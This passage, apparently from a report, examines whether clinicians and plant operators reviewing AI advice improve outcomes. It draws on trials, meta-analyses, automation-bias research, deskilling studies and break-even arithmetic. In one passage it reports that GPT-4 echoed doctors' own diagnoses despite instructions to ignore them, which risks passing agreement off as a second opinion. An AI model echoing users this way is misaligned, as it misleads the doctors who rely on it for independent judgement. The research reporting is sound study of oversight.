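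The general result depends on the overlap λ, the share of the AI's clues that the doctor already has. If λ is below half, the AI's advice always helps the doctor. Above half, it helps only once the AI's precision exceeds (p₀ + p_D)(2λ − 1), which is 0.67 in the example. Above a second, higher threshold, about 1.11 in the example, the AI does better alone. The range of AI precision in which the two work best together shrinks as the overlap grows, and with these values of p₀ and p_D it vanishes at an overlap of 75%. Above 75%, the decision should pass straight from the doctor to the AI as soon as the AI is more accurate.

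The last column of the table has the best result in every row. Whenever handing the decision to the AI is the right choice in this model, it is because people misuse its advice. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest training people to recognise when the AI's information overlaps with their own, displaying new information separately, and building AI to predict what people miss.

Amin and colleagues deduced their model from assumptions and did not test it on real decisions. An experiment with radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues gives some support to the model's main assumption. According to the summary in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), the radiologists treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own information, but also gave them too little weight. The model does not include this second mistake, which would partly offset the first.

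For early warning, the model supports sending alerts to people who don't already have the information behind them, such as a response team elsewhere in the building. New sensors could also change how much the software's information overlaps with the staff's. If a hospital installs cameras that detect a patient's pallor, the software gains a clue that only the staff had before.

### Experiments that compare people, software and both

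*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the standard summary of older experiments. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments in medicine and other fields, and measures differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

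The average includes both gains and losses. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. This fits the break-even calculation. Margondai and colleagues caution that most of the experiments used simple classifiers that predate today's language models, and that results varied enormously between experiments.

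Newer studies have not reversed the finding. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes an update of the meta-analysis in which software automatically finds and adds new experiments. By October 2026, teams' shortfall against the better partner was 0.35 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). In medicine, *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 studies and found that AI often helped clinicians but that teams rarely beat both partners. Teams did better when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output at the same time.

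Comparing a team of people and software with whichever would do better alone is a strict test because, as Ferrario and colleagues note, nobody can tell which is better until the true answers are known. A hospital with a new type of patient may not know whether its doctors or its software will do better. A team that does slightly worse than the better of the two, but much better than the other, could then be the safer choice.

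Two trials using the same written cases suggest that the design of the software also matters. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for doctors with ordinary access to GPT-4, 74% for doctors without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether a better way of working together would close the gap between doctors using AI and AI alone.

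Researchers gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to analyse each case itself, list where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, and criticise each proposed diagnosis. Seventy American doctors worked through up to six cases in an hour. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the AI's analysis first or to write down their own answers first. Two doctors then graded the answers without knowing the source of each.

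| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before they saw the AI's analysis | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then revised | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The doctors who saw the AI's analysis first and those who answered first both clearly scored higher than unaided doctors, but neither group beat the AI. The 90% in the paper's abstract appears to be the AI's median score. The gaps between the two groups, and between them and the AI, are harder to interpret, because the trial could reliably detect only a difference of at least 10 points between the groups and the AI's score came from just 30 answers. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first, a gap that is less likely to be due to chance. Among those who answered first, scores on these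 decisions rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12.

When doctors formed an opinion before seeing the AI's and pasted it into the software, the AI tended to repeat it, despite instructions to ignore it. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the doctor went first, and 3% when the AI did. A doctor could mistake this repetition for a second opinion, so answering first may be less safe than it seems. Hiding the doctor's answer from the AI until it has finished is an easy way to prevent the repetition. Even then, answering first may not help; *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a heart-sound trial in which it did not.

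A 2026 simulation of primary care consultations did not settle whether doctors and AI do better together than either does alone. Compared with the AI alone, unaided doctors had 44% lower odds of a correct answer and doctors using the AI had 24% higher odds, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. The trial was too small to rule out chance as the explanation for either difference.

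Combining people and AI may work better for writing. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals rated explanations of end-of-life care for medical validity. An estimated 85% of the AI drafts revised by a doctor earned a high score, compared with 65% of explanations by doctors alone and 53% of those by AI alone. A doctor can improve part of a draft and keep the rest, whereas overruling an alert replaces the whole answer.

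### The case for AI alone

The strongest recent argument against the first premise is the *JAMA* opinion piece mentioned earlier, which appeared in August 2026. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, answer their own question with a probable yes. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI already equals or outperforms doctors at five mental tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines, and managing long-term illness.
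2. The gap will widen, because AI is improving quickly and doctors who rely on it may lose skill.
3. Once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, a doctor who reviews its work makes the results worse.
4. AI alone will therefore probably give the best care in some workflows, and perhaps many, by 2030.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists much of the evidence that AI can outperform doctors. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 16% for 20 doctors on a subset of them. A Microsoft system solved 56 difficult cases about four times as often as doctors did, although the doctors had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Most of this evidence comes from simulations, as Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge. One exception is a trial in which patients with diabetes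 adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI and reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

For the third step, Emanuel and colleagues rely on the meta-analysis of 106 experiments, the review of 52 clinical studies and the 2024 trial of GPT-4. They also cite algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About three quarters of studies on the subject have found this aversion, which is strongest among experts. Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to introduce errors than to find them. By the break-even formula, doctors correcting such an AI would have to be 999 times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one just to break even.

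In chess, strong players with computers once beat computers alone, but by 2017 the best programs had overtaken the best teams. However, a nurse who can see the patient has information to add, unlike a chess player whose program already has the whole position. The third step is most convincing when the doctor and the AI have the same information, and weaker when the doctor can examine the patient.

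Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). They also accept that surgery and other physical procedures still need people.

Two of the four authors have business interests in the outcome. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an online primary care company. His father, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and OpenAI. In a related essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Vinod Khosla discloses an investment in a company his son co-founded, where doctors supervise AI assistants. These interests are a reason to check the evidence carefully, but they don't make the argument wrong. The physician Vinay Prasad, who finds the central claim plausible, says most *JAMA* essays are by people who profit from what they recommend.

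### The replies, and the evidence from real patients

Sumant Ranji, a doctor, says in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that doing a task better does not always improve patients' health. He draws on decades of attempts to improve hospital care by measuring whether staff follow recommended steps, some of which turned out to have little effect on patients. He also cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where a language model improved clinicians' records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures.

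Defenders of AI alone could answer that clinicians in the Kenyan trial still made the decisions, so it tested the hybrid care that Emanuel and colleagues expect to disappoint. That is a fair point about who should decide, but Ranji's objection applies to AI alone too, because a system can score well on diagnosis and still leave patients no healthier. Most research can't settle the matter. Strong, Rogers and colleagues reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI and found that most measured short-term performance on a task instead of patient outcomes.

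Another objection is that the evidence is old, but this applies to both sides. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* reports a meta-analysis of 83 studies in which AI's diagnostic accuracy averaged 52%, similar to non-specialist doctors and about 16 points below specialists. Emanuel and colleagues dismiss it because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT, but epocrates points out that the models in their own favourable studies are also out of date. Current models are considerably stronger, so the older figures probably underestimate what AI can do. A more accurate model would make human review harder to justify, but a correct diagnosis would still not guarantee a good outcome for the patient.

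Researchers at Harvard and Stanford gave OpenAI's o1-preview the real records of 76 emergency patients at three stages of their care. Two doctors judged its diagnoses alongside those of other doctors, without knowing which were the AI's. The model matched or beat the doctors at every stage, and its lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. But the model and the doctors were both giving second opinions from written records, so the test left out what a doctor learns at the bedside. Narang adds that many medical tests for AI depend on clinicians to tidy up the cases beforehand.

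Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) describes another study, which covered 461 patients in an online urgent care service. Reviewers rated the AI's treatment advice optimal in 77.1% of cases and the doctors' in 67.1%. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* objects that the complaints were simple, mostly coughs and urinary symptoms, and that the reviewers were not blinded. The AI also gave no advice in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low, and a person would have to handle those.

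No published trial seems to have compared ward staff alone, warning software alone and the two together on live patients. A hospital could safely do part of this comparison. For a random half of its alerts, the software would call the rapid response team directly, and for the other half a nurse would first decide whether the call was needed. If patients did equally well in both groups and the nurses prevented many unnecessary visits, their judgement would have improved on the model.

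The closest result from a plant is the steam saving on the Yokkaichi column, but it came from a control task with constant feedback, which has little in common with deciding whether an alarm is real.

### Do results from written cases apply to continuous warnings?

In a written case, the doctor and the AI have the same facts and must give a single answer. An alert usually leads to a second measurement, because the nurse goes to see the patient, takes new readings and asks questions rather than only reviewing the software's output.

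The balance of right and wrong answers is also different. In the earlier ward example, a model gave 114 alerts for 1,000 patients, and only 16 were right. A nurse who checks these alerts has 98 errors to correct and 16 right answers to spoil. If missing a deterioration is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, she improves on the model as long as she is at least 3.3 times as likely to dismiss a false alert as a true one:

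(16 × 20) / 98 = 3.3

A nurse who dismisses 80% of false alerts and 10% of true ones is eight times as likely to dismiss a false alert as a true one, which is easily enough to improve on the model. Even an AI that is excellent at diagnosis can need a person to check its alerts, because most of them are false when the events it predicts are rare.

It is harder for a nurse to improve on the model when it gives no alert, because it is right about 882 of these patients and wrong about 4. With the same weights, she improves on it only if she is more than 11 times as likely to call for help for a patient who will deteriorate as for one who won't. A nurse's worry can meet this standard, but only if it rarely leads her to call for help for patients who won't deteriorate.

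Review also becomes harder to justify as alerts become more accurate. At the Wigan model's highest level, 60% of the alerts were right. A nurse checking those alerts would need a ratio of at least 30, nearly four times what the nurse in the example achieves. A hospital might reasonably let such alerts call the response team directly and ask a nurse to check the less certain ones.

Short experiments also call for caution because people may respond differently to the software after repeated use. A doctor in a one-hour study has barely used it, whereas a ward nurse may have seen hundreds of its alerts. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time.

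Early-warning software can have an immediate effect, when someone first uses it, and a habituation effect, which is the change that comes with continued use. If a new alert raises the share of patients treated on time by 10 percentage points, but habituation later takes away 8, a short trial would measure five times the lasting benefit. Behaviour can even change within a day. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes an emergency department trial in which doctors used an accurate AI less as their shifts went on.

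Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring these effects separately in a trial where some staff have the software throughout, some never have it, and the rest start or stop using it at different times. The trial would also show whether the unaided decisions of staff who stop using it had improved or got worse.

### Software that passes some cases to a person

An alternative to reviewing every answer is to let the software decide the cases it handles well and pass the rest to a person. In computer science, this is called learning to defer. The software estimates, for each case, how likely it is to be right and how likely the person is to be right. It passes the case on when:

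person's chance of being right − model's chance of being right > cost of asking

The calculation counts the person's time as a loss, converted into the same units. Suppose there are 800 routine cases and 200 hard ones. The model is right in 98% of the routine cases and 60% of the hard ones, while the doctor is right in 92% and 75%.

| Who decides | Routine cases right | Hard cases right | Total out of 1,000 |
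|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 784 | 120 | 904 |
| Doctor | 736 | 150 | 886 |
| Model for routine cases, doctor for hard ones | 784 | 150 | 934 |

Dividing the cases between the model and the doctor gives better results than using either alone, even though the doctor is less accurate overall and never corrects the model. But the software has to identify the hard cases. If it sends the doctor only half of them, along with 10% of the routine ones, the total falls to about 914, and two thirds of the gain over the model alone is lost.

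*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (2023) reports a test on chest X-rays from patients who might have acute respiratory distress syndrome, a dangerous form of lung failure. In one strategy, the AI read each X-ray first and passed the uncertain ones to a doctor. This strategy was more accurate than the doctor alone for eight of nine doctors, but the improvement was statistically significant for only three.

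An ordinary alert threshold is a crude version of the same idea. It flags some patients for a nurse and in effect treats the rest, who are the majority, as needing no extra attention. But it selects patients by risk and takes no account of whether the nurse is likely to assess them more accurately than the software. A second opinion may be most useful for a patient with a middling score and unusual symptoms, and unnecessary when the score is obviously high.

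A system that defers to people needs a reliable measure of its own uncertainty to work well. Uncertainty is hardest to measure in unfamiliar cases, such as a plant start-up, which are often the ones a person should see. Engineers can add a separate check on whether the current readings resemble the training data, and have the system pass control or diagnosis to the operator when they don't.

The system also needs a realistic estimate of how people will perform. Amin and colleagues note that the usual methods assume people decide the same way whatever the AI does. But a doctor who gets only the difficult cases may tire or lose practice with ordinary ones. Accuracy also varies between doctors and between shifts, so a rule that suits one doctor or shift may not suit another.

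Finally, the designers need records of how people decided similar cases without the software, and the true outcomes of those cases. Hospitals have many such records from before they introduced alerts, but these go out of date as staff and treatments change, and collecting new ones means hiding the software's output for some patients.

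## Whether people catch the system's errors and keep the skill to do so

The second premise of the argument for leaving the final decision to people is that they catch the model's errors. A reviewer improves on a good model only by correcting enough of its mistakes, and many safety plans assume the reviewer will. AHRQ, the US agency for health care quality research, warns that people are not always effective and consistent reviewers of AI output.

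### Wrong warnings and missing warnings

An operator who trusts software too much can make two kinds of error, both forms of automation bias. A commission error is following a wrong warning, such as cutting the feed to a column because a faulty gauge shows a high level. An omission error is missing a real problem because no alarm sounded.

Omission errors matter more than false alerts in early warning. A nurse who responds to a false alert often discovers the mistake on finding the patient well. When the software misses a patient who is getting worse, nothing prompts anyone to look until the next routine check.

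The harm depends on how many cases the software catches. Suppose that ward staff on their own would notice 60% of deteriorations in time, and that with the software they respond to every alert. If the software catches a share s, and staff still notice a share q of the cases it misses, the total caught is:

s + (1 − s) × q

When software catches 80% of cases, the total caught drops only a little if staff become less watchful. Even if they catch only half of the cases the software misses, 90% are still caught. But the first Epic Sepsis Model caught only about 15% of cases in two Texas emergency departments. With software like that, the same loss of watchfulness brings the total to 57.5%, which is less than staff would catch without software. A weak warning system can therefore do harm even if all its alerts are right.

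Omission errors are also harder to study. Alert logs show what staff did after each warning, but they don't record the deteriorations that the software missed. Researchers have to find those cases, then estimate how many of them staff would have noticed without the software. Most experiments with written cases avoid this problem by always giving the doctor some advice, so they mainly test commission errors.

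### Missing a problem because no alarm sounded

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Skitka measured both errors in a simplified flight simulator. Eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Over eight sessions, they had to press a button in response to 100 events. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

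| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, out of the six events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses, out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved the overall score, but students who used it missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Overconfidence in the aid does not explain this difference, because students thought on average that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%.

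In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009), Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues argue that people are too quick to blame such errors on complacency. They studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. It helped some readers with some cases but made other decisions worse, even among readers who said they distrusted it. A reader may search the image less thoroughly, or take the absence of a mark as evidence that a suspicious area is harmless, which the designers never intended. A reader may also become less cautious about borderline cases and wait for the software before deciding. Checking false marks also leaves less time for the rest of the image. Making the software more sensitive can therefore cause people to miss more of what it leaves unmarked.

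*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, found complacency in both novices and experts when other tasks competed for their attention, as they nearly always do for ward nurses and console operators. It also concluded that simple practice does not overcome this complacency.

Breast screening provides more reassuring evidence from real patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which include those missed at screening, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI therefore does not seem to have made readers miss more. This result may not apply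 to early-warning systems on hospital wards, because a radiologist has time set aside to look at each image, whereas a nurse has to decide to check on a patient who has set off no alert.

### Following wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a 2025 randomised trial in which Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan for commission errors. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual references. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

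Three other doctors graded the answers without knowing which advice each doctor had received. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, doctors given flawed advice still got about 62% of those cases right.

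Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu reply that bad information misleads people whatever its source. The trial cannot rule this out, because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. This is a good reason not to treat the result as evidence of a special weakness in how people deal with AI. It gives less support to the second premise, which requires people to catch the software's errors, not just to catch them as well as they catch a colleague's. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

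*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a mammography experiment in which radiologists made more errors when the software's suggestion was wrong. When the software suggested the right category, they were correct about 80% of the time. When it suggested a wrong one, accuracy fell to 20% among inexperienced readers, 25% among moderately experienced readers and 46% among the most experienced.

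A clinician may also doubt a recommendation and accept it anyway. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small 2026 study, the participants were mostly nurses. They trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The paper contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists, who relied mostly on their own judgement. The AI's advice was probably easier for the dermatologists to check because they were classifying skin images, a task in their own specialty.

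### When the results contradict the software

People might correct the software after seeing enough results. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 105 and 118 doctors. Each doctor saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

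The labels had no bearing on whether patients recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
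| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors' choices limited what they could learn. In the first experiment, the average doctor left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, and so had little idea how such patients did without the drug. A ward that treats nearly every flagged patient has the same problem.

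However, a shortage of comparisons cannot fully explain why doctors overrated the drug. In the second experiment, the average doctor left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated and could see that most of them recovered. The doctors still rated a useless drug at 47 out of 100 for this group.

The task may make doctors look more gullible than they are. Participants knew nothing about the patients except the label, and Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that many probably assumed somebody had already validated the AI. Real doctors have the patient's history and colleagues to ask. But they seldom see 60 similar patients in a row and learn each result immediately, so they would find it harder to notice that the labels were wrong.

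### From planted errors to ordinary use

Experiments with planted errors show that wrong advice can mislead clinicians, but they cannot show how often it does so in practice. The effect on a hospital depends on how often the software is wrong and how much its right answers help. Suppose right advice raises a doctor's accuracy by 5 percentage points compared with no advice, and wrong advice lowers it by 25. The advice then helps on average if the software is wrong in fewer than one case in six.

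In the Pakistani trial, half of the recommendations in the flawed group were wrong. Doctors who see that many errors have good reason to become suspicious. If the software were wrong once in 100 cases, they would be misled less often overall but might be less likely to catch the errors that remain. Researchers also choose which errors to plant, and real ones may be more obvious or more subtle. Written cases leave out the nurse's check at the bedside.

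### Bainbridge's argument

Catching errors takes skill as well as attention, and skill fades without practice. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, set out this problem for industrial plants. Her argument has four steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which includes taking over when something goes wrong.
2. The operator no longer controls the process every day, so the necessary skills and knowledge fade. A formerly experienced operator may become an inexperienced one.
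3. When the operator does have to take over, something is probably wrong with the plant, so the job is harder than the everyday control the operator used to do.
4. The operator also starts without an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

The operator therefore needs more skill than before and has had less practice. Better automation makes the mismatch worse because faults become rarer. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

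Watching the automation, a job Bainbridge calls "very boring but very responsible", is no easier. Even a motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore need alarms, but somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can write numbers without taking them in.

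Bainbridge was writing about software that controls a plant, whereas early-warning software leaves the action to people. Nurses still treat patients and operators still move valves, so they keep practising those skills. The skill most at risk is noticing trouble without an alert. The AI controller on the distillation column at Yokkaichi is closer to Bainbridge's case, because operators now set the column's two difficult valves by hand only when the controller is off.

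Bainbridge also argued that operators who had learned to run plants by hand kept those skills when they became monitors, but that later generations would not have them. If she is right, a study of experienced staff soon after a system arrives could miss most of the loss of skill.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of the doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves.

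*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience.

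| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the difference.

Other changes at the centres could have caused the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed in ways that the researchers did not measure.

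The last row of the table also fits poorly with a simple loss of skill. Randomised trials have found that the software raises detection rates by about 8 points, which should have made up for the doctors' loss of skill. But the detection rate with AI was lower than before the software was introduced, although after adjustment this difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload would explain a fall both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials exaggerated the software's benefit because doctors in those trials had also become worse at working without it.

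Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that people with decades of experience could lose it in three months, and thinks their habits may have changed. The doctors also did almost half of their examinations without AI during this time, so they still got practice. In separate eye-tracking research, doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on. A doctor who gets used to waiting for a mark may search less actively on days when no marks appear.

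Some clinically important results did not get worse. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before and slightly more cancers (eight compared with six), but both are too rare in a study of this size to support firm conclusions.

In their reply to critics, the researchers say they designed the study to generate hypotheses. Sánchez also sees it as a signal that needs a better test.

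### Later evidence on lost skill

A Norwegian trial provides a partial test. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

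| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. A loss of skill is still possible, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors extends to a fall from about 28% to 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland.

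Pedersen and colleagues tested the Norwegian doctors after the software had gone, while the Polish study tested doctors during months when they were still using it on other days. Both results would be right if the software changes habits more than skill, because the Polish doctors would then do worse on their days without it and the Norwegian doctors would recover once it had gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI, which may mean they had never relied on it.

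Pedersen and colleagues describe another study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection rates without AI held steady over three years. Doctors may improve over that time for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. AI may even help trainees. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with the software got better results in later colonoscopies, but the study covered only six doctors.

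The evidence from control rooms is less direct. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, surveyed the 92 participants in the simulated formaldehyde plant. Those with prioritised alarms and paper procedures rated their procedures slightly higher than the other groups did, including the group with AI advice. These ratings do not show whether participants would have caught bad advice, and a single session cannot show how an operator's skill changes over years. Aviation may be a closer comparison, since pilots also spend long periods monitoring automation. Budzyń and colleagues cite research that found heavy use of automation weakened pilots' manual flying.

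### Ways to help people catch errors

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, recommends that clinicians form their own judgement before seeing the software's, and that they pause whenever the AI's output conflicts with what they find at the bedside. Having clinicians judge first is a reasonable idea, but the evidence for it is weak. In the trial of 70 American doctors using GPT-4, those who answered first did no better than those who saw the AI's analysis first.

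On a ward, an alert can arrive before the nurse has had a chance to assess the patient. But at each scheduled check, the nurse could record whether the patient seems worrying before seeing the software's score. The hospital would then have a list of patients who worried the nurse but not the software, which would help it find cases where the software should have raised an alert but didn't.

Software can show how reliable its advice is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 doctors trained in AI worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (confidence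 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The rating was averaged from the scores of three other language models, so it gave doctors a second opinion as well as a reminder to be careful. The trial cannot show which of these helped. If all three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light would presumably be green and might make the doctor more confident in a wrong answer.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explaining an AI system's advice does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations.

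Reliability ratings on advice don't help with omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system gave no advice about it. Bainbridge's principle that automatic systems should make their failures obvious is more useful for these errors. For example, a hospital screen could show the age of the readings behind each score, so that a nurse can tell a stable patient from one whose blood pressure nobody has taken for four hours.

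Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. They also found that two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that telling airline pilots they would be accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people in general.

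### Ways to keep the skill

Hospitals and plants can use planted errors to measure how many mistakes their staff catch. Doing this during live work is risky because a planted error that nobody catches could harm a patient. Bainbridge also warns against artificially raising a system's failure rate, since operators will stop trusting it. If software is wrong in 1% of cases, planting errors in another 1% doubles the error rate staff see. Recorded cases and simulators avoid these problems, although staff know they are being tested. A good set of test cases would include some in which the software fails to give a warning when it should.

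Simulators also let people practise for rare emergencies. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach an operator how a process behaves, but that learning to react quickly and accurately required a realistic one. Because no simulator can reproduce a fault its designers have not thought of, she argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of set responses to particular faults.

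The most direct way to keep a skill is to use it. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues recommend scheduled periods with the AI off, in routine work or in simulation. They argue that moving a doctor's effort from one task to another is not harmful in itself, provided the doctor can still cope when the AI fails or misleads.

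Periods without AI may not be enough to preserve skill. The Polish doctors worked without it in nearly half of their examinations, and their detection rate still fell. If it fell because they had come to wait for the software, they may have needed to practise active searching, not just work with the software off. When the software improves care, patients also lose that benefit while it is off.

Van de Sande and colleagues also advise hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. This works better for a department than for one doctor. If a doctor's detection rate is about 25%, two sets of 100 examinations will typically differ by around 6 points by chance alone, which is as large as the fall in Poland. Serious deteriorations on a ward are rarer than adenomas, and serious faults in a plant are rarer still, so a plant can realistically measure its operators' unaided skill only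 in a simulator.

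## Whether people can respond in time

The third premise is that people can act in time to change the outcome. Plant engineers can often test it with simple arithmetic before anything goes wrong.

### A time budget for a filling tank

Suppose an alarm sounds when a tank is 80% full and the level is rising by 2 percentage points a minute. The staff have 10 minutes before the tank overflows.

| Task | Minutes |
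|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 1 |
| Work out the cause | 4 |
| Close a valve in the field | 4 |
| Left over | 1 |

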